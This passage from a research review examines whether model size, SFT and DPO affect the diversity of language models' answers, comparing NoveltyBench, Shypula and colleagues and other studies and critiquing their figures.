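They report that variety did not recover on any task, and their figures support this for mathematics, code and questions about contested values. On GSM8K, the distance between answers was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, while accuracy fell from 93 to 75 per cent. On HumanEval, the answers became more alike.

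Summaries are a clear exception.

| Summarisation task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum (one-sentence news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

On TL;DR, direct answers recovered most of the lost distance, but they were also worse. The judge preferred Think's CNN/DailyMail summaries to the human-written references 98 per cent of the time with reasoning and 50 per cent without, so some of the recovered variety may come from bad summaries. The models had also never been trained to answer with an empty reasoning section, so odd behaviour is likely. Still, these results do not support the claim that the loss comes entirely from the weights rather than the format.

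### Counting questions with only one answer

Liu instead grouped ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions by their wording. All ten answers to a question about eating watermelon seeds fell into one group, because they all explained that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. Answers to a question about what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride fell into several groups, because some gave the popular misquotation and others the historical wording.

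| Model | Questions with a single group, of 200 | Average groups, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 2 (1.0%) | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 57 (28.5%) | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0 | 9.28 |
| after SFT | 3 (1.5%) | 8.63 |
| after DPO (Zephyr) | 8 (4.0%) | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0 | 9.46 |
| after SFT | 0 | 9.02 |
| after DPO and RLVR (Tulu 3) | 1 (0.5%) | 9.31 |

The three base models are nearly identical on this measure, so differences between them can't explain much of the difference between the tuned models. Real training can also fall well short of its theoretical target. Under the formula, β = 0.1 would turn even mild preferences into near-certainty, yet Zephyr's answers still fell into about eight groups out of ten.

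The figure of 28.5 per cent for Qwen depends on answer length, which Liu limited to 40 tokens in the main experiments. In a separate test on 50 questions, the single-group rate was 32 per cent with that limit, 10 per cent with 100 tokens and 8 per cent with 200, while the base model stayed near zero at all three lengths. Longer answers leave more room for small differences in wording, so part of the drop is an effect of the measure. Even so, 28.5 per cent is much too high an estimate for answers of ordinary length.

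Liu's paper also contradicts itself on how the rate changes with the similarity cut-off. According to the main text, the rate rises as the cut-off becomes stricter, but according to the appendix, it falls. Only a fall makes sense, because a stricter cut-off merges fewer answers. The difference between base and tuned Qwen is too large for this inconsistency to overturn, but small differences between models are less reliable.

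### Does SFT or DPO do the damage?

Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse and that SFT largely preserves variety. This conflicts less than it seems to with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that, on average, the largest loss occurs at SFT in both of their lines.

Liu's conclusion rests mostly on the single-group rate in the Zephyr series, where the number of single-group questions rose from 0 to 3 after SFT and from 3 to 8 after DPO. But the average number of groups fell slightly more at SFT (0.65) than at DPO (0.62). In the Tulu 3 series, that average fell at SFT and then partly recovered over DPO and RLVR. The best evidence for Liu's view is the average entropy of next-token probabilities, which in the Zephyr series fell from 1.18 to 1.06 at SFT and then to 0.78 at DPO. Liu also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that a diversity score fell from 20.8 to 10.8 per cent after DPO.

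Grouping answers by wording, as Liu's method does, may also hide much of what SFT does. In the Olmo 3 Think line, SFT raised the variety of wording on TruthfulQA from 0.46 to 0.62, while the distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.353 to 0.119.

The training data account for much of the rest. Both papers test on TruthfulQA, where the Olmo 3 Instruct line behaves as Liu would predict, losing 8 points at SFT and 48 at DPO. The Think line instead loses 66 points at SFT and 13 at DPO. The two lines share a base model, questions and measure, but their training data differ, and the Instruct line's SFT began from a model that SFT had already narrowed. That first round of SFT had cut the distance between answers on TruthfulQA from the base model's 0.353 to 0.119, and the second round, on a broader dataset, raised it to 0.327.

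The order of training stages also matters, because a stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left. DPO removed 4 points from a Think model that had 38 left, and 23 points from an Instruct model that had 62 left. Karouzos and colleagues propose that when a model has already narrowed, the preferred and rejected answers in a training pair both lie close to its usual answer, so training on the pair changes little. On this evidence, it makes little sense to ask which method narrows models in general. A comparison between sizes should measure each stage separately, since a small model and a large one could lose their variety at different stages.

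Neither paper makes that comparison. Karouzos and colleagues study only 7B models. Liu tests two sizes of one family, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, but only to measure how well uncertainty about the next token predicts a wrong answer. The single-group rates come from one size in each family. Liu also could not divide Qwen's large loss between SFT and later training, because Qwen's developers have not published a version that stops after SFT.

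## Do larger tuned models give more varied answers to open-ended questions?

Larger tuned models usually gave fewer different answers than smaller ones in the same family when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University put 1,100 open-ended requests to 20 models, ten times each (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025, *NOVELTYBENCH*; a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied typicality bias). The researchers wrote 100 of the requests, which ask for a random choice (such as the roll of an imaginary 20-sided die), a fact with many right answers (such as a capital city in Africa), a piece of creative writing, or an opinion. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o selected these as requests that ought to have many good answers, and its judgements matched the researchers' on 85 per cent of the 100 they checked.

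### What counts as another answer

NoveltyBench counts two answers as different if someone who had read one would probably gain from reading the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a small language model on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The model agreed with the human labels on 79 per cent of the test pairs.

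To count the different answers in a set of ten, the software puts the first answer in its own group. It compares each later answer with a randomly chosen member of every existing group, adds it to the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. The "distinct" score is the final number of groups, from 1 to 10.

An accuracy of 79 per cent is worrying because mistakes build up over ten answers. If the judge got a random 21 per cent of its comparisons wrong, ten copies of one answer would score about 2, since a single mistake is enough to create a second group, and ten different answers would score only about 5.4. The published averages run from 1.76 to 6.74, outside this range at both ends, so the judge must do better than 79 per cent on easy pairs such as near-copies. Its mistakes probably still make the gap between varied and repetitive models look smaller than it is.

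A second score, utility, also depends on quality. It imagines a user who reads one answer and then asks for another with probability p, which the researchers call patience and set to 0.8. For ten answers,

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p¹⁰) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, as estimated by a reward model, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The first answer carries 22 per cent of the weight, the second 18 per cent and the tenth 3 per cent. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times over would score 2.2 out of 10.

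### Fewer answers from larger models

The benchmark includes two model families with published sizes. Each score is an average over all prompts, with ten independent samples per prompt at a temperature of 1.

| Size | Release | Distinct answers, of 10 | Utility, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Gemma 2 | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| 9B | Gemma 2 | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| 27B | Gemma 2 | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| 1B | Llama 3.2 | 6.74 | 2.81 |
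| 3B | Llama 3.2 | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| 405B | Llama 3.1 | 3.20 | 3.39 |

In Gemma 2, nearly all of the fall comes between 2B and 9B. The further drop of 0.22 at 27B is small enough that it could be sampling noise. For counts between 1 and 10, the standard error of an average over 1,100 prompts can be as high as 0.14, though it is probably lower.

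The Llama scores don't fall steadily with size. The 8B model gives slightly more varied answers than the 3B model, and the 405B model gives clearly more varied answers than the 70B model. But both reversals compare models from different releases, and Meta may have changed its tuning between them. Within release 3.2, the score falls from 6.74 at 1B to 5.10 at 3B, and within release 3.1 it falls from 5.24 at 8B to 3.20 at 405B. The 70B model is the only one from release 3.3, so its low score could be due to the release as much as to its size.

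Model family matters about as much as size. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are nearly the same size, but Llama gave two more distinct answers out of ten.

Most of the other developers have not said how large their models are, but the product names give a rough order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku (1.76 against 1.94), and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.25 against 2.81). But GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4o mini (2.88 against 2.65). Cohere's smallest model, Command R7B, was its most varied at 3.58, while Command R and Command R+ scored 2.68 and 2.79. The differences are small, and these models probably differ in many ways besides size.

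The smallest models differed in how useful their answers were. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of all 20 models, so its extra answers were useful. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of any model but had the lowest utility in its family, so many of its answers must have been poor.

Which model size scores higher depends on the patience setting. Suppose a large model gives three different answers worth 8 points each before it starts repeating itself, and a small one gives five worth 6 points each. If the user reads only the first answer, the large model scores higher, by 8 to 6. It still does at a patience of 0.5, by 7.0 to 5.8, but at 0.8 the small model scores slightly higher, by 4.5 to 4.4. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the Gemma and Llama families, where the larger models were better when only one answer counted, but their utility fell faster as patience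 rose.

The researchers wrote 100 of the prompts themselves, along with eight answers to each. These answers varied more than most models' answers did, even though the eight people who wrote them all worked or studied at the same university. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the models' lack of variety. Of 67 papers presenting new benchmarks that the researchers surveyed, over 90 per cent judged models on a single answer or their best one.

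All 20 models were released in early 2025 or before, and the several generations released since then may behave differently. Larger models usually gave less varied answers, but all 20 had already been tuned, so the scores don't measure how much variety each model lost in tuning.

### Lists of airports

The dip at 70B also appears in a quite different test. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) told models to play a traveller of a given age and education, and to say how likely they were to fly to each of 300 US airports over the next year. The researchers repeated the request 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. For a traveller from Indianapolis, three Llama models named the following numbers of airports:

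| Tuned model | Airports in the first reply | Airports across 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30 | 54 |

The paper also reports averages of 71.6, 29.3 and 45.2 airports for the same three models. These lie between the counts for one reply and for 20 replies, so they seem to be averaged over pools of different sizes.

Across 20 replies, the 405B model named many more different airports than the 70B model, mainly because its lists were longer. Between the first reply and the twentieth, the total grew by 80 per cent for the 405B model and 68 per cent for the 70B model, so the two varied about equally from one reply to the next. The 8B model's total more than tripled, so its answers varied much more than those of the two larger models.

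Some of the 8B model's variety may come from difficulty with the task. It often ignored the requested format, and the original software could read only 6 of its 20 replies. Huang and colleagues recovered the rest by allowing longer replies and searching the text for airport codes and probabilities. The model's probabilities typically added up to 1.29 instead of 1. The study has no data from real travellers, so nobody checked whether the extra airports were plausible destinations.

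This test and NoveltyBench used the same three Llama releases at 8B, 70B and 405B. Their agreement therefore makes it more likely that Llama 3.3 70B really does give a narrow range of answers, but it is only weak evidence about 70B models in general.

Stating probabilities is also a different task from answering a question. A model could give Chicago a probability of 17 per cent when asked for a list and still recommend it every time someone asks where to fly.

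The most likely answer also often changed with model size. Huang and colleagues compared each model's most likely destination for 20 traveller profiles. The 70B and 405B models matched on only 30 per cent of the profiles, and the 70B and 8B models on 5 per cent. A user who moves to a larger model may therefore get a different set of answers as well as a narrower one.

### One story for each prompt

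Guo and colleagues found that variety of meaning in stories written by Qwen2.5 models stayed flat from 0.5B to 32B rather than falling. This is compatible with NoveltyBench's results, because Guo and colleagues measured variety across prompts, not among repeated answers to one prompt.

Guo and colleagues take the distinction between these two kinds of variety from Kirk and colleagues (2024). They report that Kirk and colleagues found models much less varied, in both words and meaning, after preference tuning than after SFT. But in Guo and colleagues' own test of OLMo, DPO increased the variety of words. They attribute the disagreement to the difference in tasks.

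Guo and colleagues also tested the effect of storing a model's parameters at lower precision, which people often do to run large models on limited hardware. When they reduced Qwen2.5 models to 4 bits, variety in meaning did not change. Variety of words fell, most of all in the smaller models, and variety of sentence structures fell, mainly in the larger ones. Researchers who compressed only their largest model and then measured variety in wording or grammar could mistake the effect of compression for an effect of size.

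### Variety from incoherence

Very small models can score well on variety because their answers make no sense. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. It collected 50 answers from each model to each of 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, and compared the answers by embedding similarity. The title refers to earlier work in English by Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that models give answers much like their own previous answers and each other's.

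Gemma 3 270M and Gemma 3 1B appeared to give highly varied answers in languages such as Japanese and Basque. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the grammar had broken down and many answers were incoherent strings of characters. Such strings have little in common, so an embedding measure places them far apart.

The breakdown also explains the few exceptions to the study's main result. Two answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657 when two people wrote them, 0.750 when two different models did, and 0.857 when the same model wrote both. Only eight of the 253 possible model pairs gave answers that were less similar than two people's, and all eight included Gemma 3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, whose output outside English also broke down.

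Something similar may have happened with Llama 3.2 1B in NoveltyBench, since it gave many distinct answers but had low utility. That explanation fits Gemma 2 2B poorly, because its answers had the highest utility of any model. The trend also changes little without the 1B Llama model, since the 3B and 8B models gave about five distinct answers and the two largest gave about three.

Davey and colleagues also compared how uniform a model's answers were in each language with how well it translated into that language. To measure uniformity, they took the similarity among the model's answers and subtracted the similarity among people's answers. This difference was larger where the model translated better, with each of three embedding models. The difference averaged 0.20, and it was about 0.04 larger for each standard deviation of improvement in translation. Removing the cases in which a model often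 answered in the wrong language did not weaken the relationship, so broken output from weak models doesn't explain it.

Larger models generally translate better, so this result is what one would expect if variety falls with size. But the analysis did not include size as a factor, and the researchers did not test whether changing a model's ability also changes its variety. Developers may also do more tuning in the languages their models handle best. Davey and colleagues speculate that tuning matters, because OLMo 2 and Mistral models kept more variety than others and may have had lighter tuning.

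### A base model, and two sizes after tuning

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) come closer to separating the effects of size and tuning in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*. They tested whether a small model improves if it answers a question many times and software picks the most typical answer. This worked well for mathematics but barely helped with open-ended questions, because the answers were so alike that there was little to choose between. When they asked Qwen2.5-3B "Should I buy a horse?" 64 times, every answer opened the same way, and they differed only in which considerations they listed.

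To find out whether the model's small size or its tuning was responsible, the researchers grouped answers by meaning and recorded the share in the largest group.

| Qwen2.5 model | Prompts | Median share in the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 120 | 38% |
| 3B tuned | 120 | 97% |
| 7B tuned | 20 | 100% |

Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that the narrowing follows tuning, not size. The two 3B models differ sharply, and the 7B model shows no sign of recovery. A moderate recovery should have been visible, since the share could have fallen well below 97 per cent. But the 7B result rests on only 20 prompts, and they call it suggestive, not decisive. They also did not test the 7B base model, so the base-to-tuned gap at 7B is unknown.

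The paper reports eight samples per prompt for all three models, but the 97 per cent figure does not fit that number. With eight answers, the largest group's share must be a multiple of 12.5 per cent, so a median over 120 prompts could be 94 or 100 per cent but not 97. A share of 97 per cent does match 62 answers out of 64, the number of samples in the main experiment. The base model's 38 per cent matches three out of eight. The two 3B models seem to have had different numbers of samples, which weakens the comparison.

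The grouping method is another problem. The software repeatedly merges the two closest answers or groups until only one group remains, then finds the biggest jump in distance between successive merges and undoes every merge after it. Unless there is no jump, it always undoes at least the last merge. So the method should nearly always leave two or more groups, and a median of 100 per cent should be impossible unless the answers were practically identical. The method can also exaggerate narrowing. If one of eight answers is very unusual, the biggest jump may come when it joins the rest, and the other seven will then count as one group even if they differ a good deal.

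Ahmed and Elafifi report that their findings hold when they use a fixed cut-off instead, and the method alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 38 versus 97 per cent. But part of the difference could come from the format, because they gave the base model plain text without a chat template. The base model's answers were also worse, by 2.23 points out of 10, so some of its variety was of little use.

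These results seem to clash with NoveltyBench, where tuned models of 2B and 3B gave more than five distinct answers out of ten. NoveltyBench did not test Qwen, which may simply give less varied answers. The two studies' counts also can't be compared directly, because they define distinct answers differently. Ahmed and Elafifi point out that an embedding of a whole answer reflects its framing and layout as well as its content, so answers that share a template tend to be grouped together. NoveltyBench instead counts two answers as different if a reader would gain from seeing the second. Someone deciding whether to buy a horse, for example, might well gain from a second answer that raised new considerations.

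### Base models and their training text

Models also lose variety at stages other than tuning. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) compared three model families with their publicly available training text. They took openings of a few tokens from that text, had each model continue them for a few more tokens, and compared the results with the original continuations.

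Their main measure extends the Vendi score. It subtracts the entropy of the openings alone from the entropy of the openings and continuations together, which isolates the variety that the openings don't explain, and converts the result into an effective number of different continuations. The table gives results for 20,000 openings, with tokens sampled from the model's full probability distribution at a temperature of 1.

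| Model | Training text | Model's continuations | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, about 1B | 263 | 242 | 8% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 266 | 236 | 11% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 266 | 240 | 10% |
| OLMo, about 1B | 339 | 297 | 12% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 339 | 298 | 12% |

Every model's output was less varied than its training text, and the gap was no smaller for the larger models. The Pythia rows are the better test of size because those models were trained on the same text. The OLMo models belong to different generations, so other differences between them could have cancelled out an effect of size and left their gaps equal.

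Wu and Farnia counted the countries mentioned in OLMo's continuations and found less variety than in the training text. The mentions in the training text were as varied as if 54 countries had appeared equally often, and those in the continuations as if 42 had. When the model always chose the most likely token, the number fell to 27, and the UK and the United States together received 40 per cent of the mentions, compared with 13 per cent in the training text.

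Continuations of two to four tokens are very different from jokes or advice. The shortfall also appeared with continuations of up to 64 tokens in the three original models, though it shrank when a longer opening left less to decide. The exact percentages also depend on the number of samples, since the gap widened as the researchers added more. Still, the Pythia results give no reason to think that a larger base model automatically starts with more variety. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that during OLMo's pretraining, the variety of meaning in its stories rose early and then levelled off, while the variety of its words kept growing.

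Results for base models also help make up for the main weakness of NoveltyBench, which is that it includes none. The tuned Gemma 2 27B gave 2.63 fewer distinct answers than the tuned Gemma 2 2B. The 27B model could have lost fewer distinct answers in tuning only if its base model gave more than 2.63 fewer than the 2B base model. It could have kept a larger share of its variety only if its base model were little more than half as varied as the 2B base model.

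Such a large difference between base models seems unlikely. The three Pythia models were within 3 per cent of one another. Liu's three base models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, all produced more than nine groups from ten answers, and larger base models wrote more varied stories in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. A small base model might score unusually high because some of its output is incoherent, which would make the required difference more plausible. Otherwise, tuning most likely removed more variety from the 27B Gemma 2 model than from the 2B model, though Google may also have tuned the two differently.

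## Does the result change when only good answers count?

Varied text can be useless, as random characters are, so in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Alexander Shypula and colleagues measure effective semantic diversity, the variety of meaning among only those answers that pass a quality test. Larger models usually do somewhat better than smaller ones on this measure, whereas smaller models do better on raw variety. But the larger models' advantage is smaller among tuned models than among base models, so it is poor evidence that size restores what tuning removes.

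Suppose two models each write ten slogans for a bakery. The small model produces seven different slogans, three of them usable, and the large model produces four, all usable. The small model has more raw variety (seven slogans to four) but less effective variety (three usable slogans to four). The large model still repeats itself more. Six of its ten usable samples are repeats, compared with one of four for the small model if four of its samples are usable. The result also depends on the standard for usability, because if five of the small model's seven slogans were acceptable, it would have more effective variety than the large model.

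A quality test can also reject good answers. The annotators in *Verbalized Sampling* preferred familiar text, and a judge with the same preference will mark down some of the unusual answers that a measure of variety is supposed to find.

### Judging programs by running them

Shypula and colleagues avoid this problem for code by not using a judge. They took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the question from each, leaving a description of the input, an example and the first line of a function. In one task, the input is rows of four numbers, and the model has to write a function that processes them without being told how. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something, and two programs have the same meaning if they return identical outputs on every test. The score is the number of valid programs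 with different meanings, divided by 32.

This is a low bar, since a valid program need not do anything useful. Programs can also easily count as different, because the comparison includes the type of the output. The same numbers returned as a list and as a tuple (two ways of storing a sequence in Python) count as two meanings. The researchers ran a second version that accepted only lists of whole numbers, so that outputs could no longer differ only in type, and larger models still did better.

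For writing, they used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs. A pair's score is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity).

Two stories that each have a quality of 0.8 score 0.19 if their similarity is 0.7. The score multiplies the two qualities, so improving both stories by 10 per cent raises it by 21 per cent. A model can therefore gain a lot on this measure while its stories grow more alike.

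### The effect of size

The researchers compared 7B or 8B models with 70B models from the same family, using base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and three prompt formats. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A positive d means the larger models had higher effective diversity, and the researchers count anything above 0.8 as large. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as big as the one observed if model size had no effect.

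| Models compared | Code, d | Code, p | Writing, d | Writing, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 | 0.017 | 0.53 | under 0.001 |
| Base only | 0.56 | 0.063 | 3.35 | 0.031 |
| Tuned only | 0.27 | 0.070 | 0.42 | 0.006 |
| Preference-tuned only | 0.20 | 0.277 | not given | not given |

The pooled result for code combines base and tuned models, so it doesn't show whether size helps after tuning. Among preference-tuned models, the kind most people use, the effect of size on code is small and could easily be due to chance. In writing, the effect remains after tuning but is much weaker than among base models.

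The p-values for base models come from only six pairs, and with six pairs this test cannot give a p-value below 0.031, however large the effect. These six pairs also come from just two pairs of models, each tried with three prompt formats, so they provide less evidence than six independent comparisons would.

Tuning raised effective diversity overall (d = 1.34 in code and 1.50 in writing), so by this measure there was on average no loss for increased size to restore. Large base models had higher effective diversity than small ones because more of their output was usable, but tuning let the small models catch up.

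### One recipe at two sizes

The paper's appendix lists each model's writing scores, which allows a comparison close to the four-model one. The scores are averages over the three prompt formats, on a scale of 0 to 100. Raw variety is the judge's score before weighting for quality. The Allen Institute for AI made the Tulu models by tuning Llama base models, with nominally the same recipe at both sizes. Meta made the Chat and Instruct models.

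| Model | Effective, 7B or 8B | Effective, 70B | Raw, 7B or 8B | Raw, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 4.8 | 7.0 | 78 | 76 |
| Tulu 2, SFT | 12.3 | 16.6 | 68 | 53 |
| Tulu 2, DPO | 13.4 | 16.6 | 61 | 47 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 3.4 | 5.4 | 68 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 9.3 | 15.3 | 72 | 66 |
| Tulu 3, SFT | 19.4 | 19.4 | 59 | 55 |
| Tulu 3, DPO | 19.2 | 18.5 | 32 | 27 |
| Tulu 3, final | 18.8 | 18.1 | 28 | 26 |
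| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 4.0 | 7.5 | 51 | 44 |

The larger models do not recover raw variety. After DPO, the 7B Tulu 2 model kept 78 per cent of its base model's variety, and the 70B model kept 61 per cent. At the end of the Tulu 3 recipe, the 8B model had kept 39 per cent and the 70B model 40 per cent. The gap between base and tuned models in Tulu 3 is slightly smaller at 70B than at 8B, at 40 points rather than 44, but only because the larger base model was less varied to begin with.

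The effective scores for Tulu 3 are quite different. Before tuning, the 70B model scored 15.3 and the 8B model 9.3, but after tuning the 70B model no longer led. Tuning raised the 8B model's average quality from 33 to 89 and lowered its raw variety from 72 to 28. Its effective score still doubled because quality counts twice. The 70B base model already wrote better stories, so it had less to gain from tuning.

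Meta's own models are the exception, with lower effective scores than their base models. The 70B versions kept a somewhat larger share of their base models' scores than the smaller versions did (49 against 42 per cent in Llama 3.1, and 78 against 72 per cent in Llama 2). This is the only sign of restoration in the table, and it is weak because the larger models still lost more points in both generations. Much of the loss also seems to come from the prompt format. The quality of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's stories fell from 69 to 36 when the prompt included two worked examples.

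The listed scores also don't reproduce the paper's statistics. Calculated from those scores, the effect of model size on effective diversity in writing is about 0.9 for base models instead of the reported 3.35, and about 0.3 for tuned models instead of 0.42. The scores may come from a different run. Size matters less after tuning in both sets of figures, but the 3.35 figure deserves little weight.

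### Repetition among the valid programs

To test whether tuned models repeat themselves within their good output, Shypula and colleagues discarded the invalid programs and compared the rest. They measured the share of pairs with different meanings, which settles at a stable value as the sample grows. Dividing the number of different programs by the number of valid ones would give a ratio that falls as the sample grows. For example, a model that can write only ten different programs would score at most 10 out of 32 with 32 valid programs, and at most 10 out of 320 with 320.

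Preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models (d = −1.31), as did models tuned with reinforcement learning (d = −3.12). They came out ahead overall only because many more of their programs ran. This matches the bakery example and the finding in Olmo 3 that part of the lost variety was real narrowing, not just the removal of errors.

The paper doesn't compare sizes this way in its main results or appendices, so the larger models' advantage in code might come entirely from writing more programs that run. The writing scores suggest this, since the 70B models were less varied than the smaller ones in every row of the table until the scores accounted for quality.

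### Why NoveltyBench disagrees

NoveltyBench also weights answers by quality, and Gemma 2's weighted score fell as model size increased. Poor answers from the smallest model do not explain this decline. That model's score of 4.63 requires its new answers to have averaged at least 5.7 out of 10, even if all of them came before any repeats, where they count most. So whether quality counts does not fully explain the difference between the two studies.

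The type of task explains some of the difference. Shypula and colleagues ran three further tests with ten prompts each. Larger models had more effective diversity in creative writing (d = 0.47) and argumentative writing (d = 0.54), but smaller models scored slightly higher in brainstorming (d = −0.34, p = 0.645). Larger models wrote no better brainstorming answers than smaller ones, so higher quality could not make up for their repetition. Many NoveltyBench requests, such as naming a capital city in Africa or telling a joke, are more like brainstorming than writing a program. Small models can answer such requests adequately, but the programs they write often crash.

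Differences between model families explain less of the disagreement between the two studies, because both include 8B and 70B Llama models. However, NoveltyBench's 70B model is from a later release than its 8B model.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, come close to isolating the remaining explanations. (This is a different Liu from the author of *The Alignment Tax*.) They took 200 of NoveltyBench's prompts from real users, along with its software for judging quality and spotting repeats, but they told each model to list every answer it could think of. They repeated the request until they had 50 answers, and then added up the quality of the different ones. Their measure, diversity coverage, divides this total by 500, the score for 50 different answers of perfect quality. These are some of the 18 open models they tested:

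| Tuned model | Different answers, of 50 | Average quality, of 10 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.8 | 2.4 | 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 | 3.4 | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4 | 4.2 | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 31.4 | 3.0 | 16.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.7 | 4.1 | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.2 | 4.5 | 19.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.5 | 3.3 | 18.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.9 | 3.9 | 23.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.2 | 4.3 | 22.2% |
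| OLMo 2 1B | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.4 | 4.2 | 21.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.4 | 4.3 | 23.2% |

The largest model in each family gives fewer different answers than the smallest, but its answers are better. Coverage rises with size in Llama, peaks at a middle size in Qwen and Gemma 3, and is roughly flat in OLMo 2. The number of different answers is slightly higher for Gemma 3 at 12B than at 1B, so Liu and colleagues' claim that this number is inversely proportional to size is too strong.

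Of the four Llama models that appear in both studies, the 8B and 70B ones are the most informative. In NoveltyBench, the 70B model gave fewer than half as many different answers as the 8B model, and its quality-weighted score was lower. When asked for lists, the 70B model gave only 13 per cent fewer different answers than the 8B model, and it came out slightly ahead once quality was counted. The form of the request therefore seems to matter a great deal. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, while NoveltyBench draws each answer in a fresh conversation.

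The number of answers probably matters less. Liu and colleagues varied it from 1 to 200 on NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts, and the ranking of models barely changed. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compared equal numbers of answers from models and people. Larger samples covered more of the range of human answers, but the models still fell short of people at the largest size tested.

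The result also depends on how good an answer must be to count. In Shypula and colleagues' test, a program that crashes scores zero. In NoveltyBench and in diversity coverage, the lowest quality score is 1, so even a worthless answer adds to the score if it is new. Fifty different nonsense answers would score 10 per cent on diversity coverage, slightly more than Llama 3.2 1B did.

A stricter quality threshold would favour the larger models. OLMo 2's different answers have an average quality score of 2.8 at 1B (standard deviation 1.8) and 4.0 at 32B (standard deviation 2.5). If those scores followed a bell curve, about two of the 1B model's answers would score above 6, compared with about six of the 32B model's. This estimate is rough because real scores can't fall below 1, but it shows how two models with nearly equal coverage can give a user very different numbers of good answers.

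The same caution applies to the leading commercial models of early 2026. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had coverage of 20 to 21 per cent, below the 1B OLMo model. They gave fewer different answers than that model, but their answers were better on average. None of these results shows whether larger models regain diversity lost in instruction tuning, because Liu and colleagues tested no base models.

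### More answers for the same computation

The comparisons so far have used the same number of answers from each model, although a small model needs less compute per answer. Shypula and colleagues divided effective diversity in code by the number of parameters and found that small models, down to about 500 million parameters, were the most efficient.

Dividing by parameters makes this result almost inevitable. A 70B model is 140 times as large as a 0.5B one, so if the small model scored 1 per cent, the large one would need to score 140 per cent to match it. The calculation also depends on the small model continuing to find new programs as it draws more samples, and 32 samples per task are not enough to show that it would. The researchers call for a test of whether some models run out of new programs sooner than others.

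*The Larger the Better?* (2024) describes a fairer method, which gives each model the same budget of computation or time and lets it draw as many samples as fit. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024), three samples from Gemma 2 9B took about as much computation as one from Gemma 2 27B. With equal computation, the smaller model solved more problems at least once at every difficulty level of MATH, a test of competition mathematics. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found the same on MATH for Llama 3 at 8B and 70B, but on other tasks the better size depended on the budget. These studies count problems solved, so they don't measure whether a model solves a problem in different ways.

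Liu and colleagues' results allow an estimate for open-ended answers. When Llama 3.1 8B gave 200 answers instead of 20 to the hand-written prompts, the total quality of its different answers grew fivefold, so it repeated itself more but still produced many new answers. A 70B model needs about nine times as much computation per word. Since the 8B and 70B models had similar coverage when they gave the same number of answers, the 8B model should reach roughly four or five times the total quality of the 70B model for the same computation, if its answers to other prompts accumulate at a similar rate.

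The sampling method also matters. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) varied the prompt between attempts at programming problems, which helped weaker Qwen2.5 models more than stronger ones. GPT-4o mini solved more problems when it was first asked for several solution ideas than when it was sampled directly, for the same number of generated tokens.

Sampling many answers takes computation, and someone also has to find the good ones. When software can test each program automatically, discarding the failures takes little effort, so a small model sampled many times is a sensible choice. This is less practical when a person has to judge the answers, as with a baker who must read all 200 slogans to find a good one.

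## Do larger tuned models try more ways of solving a problem?

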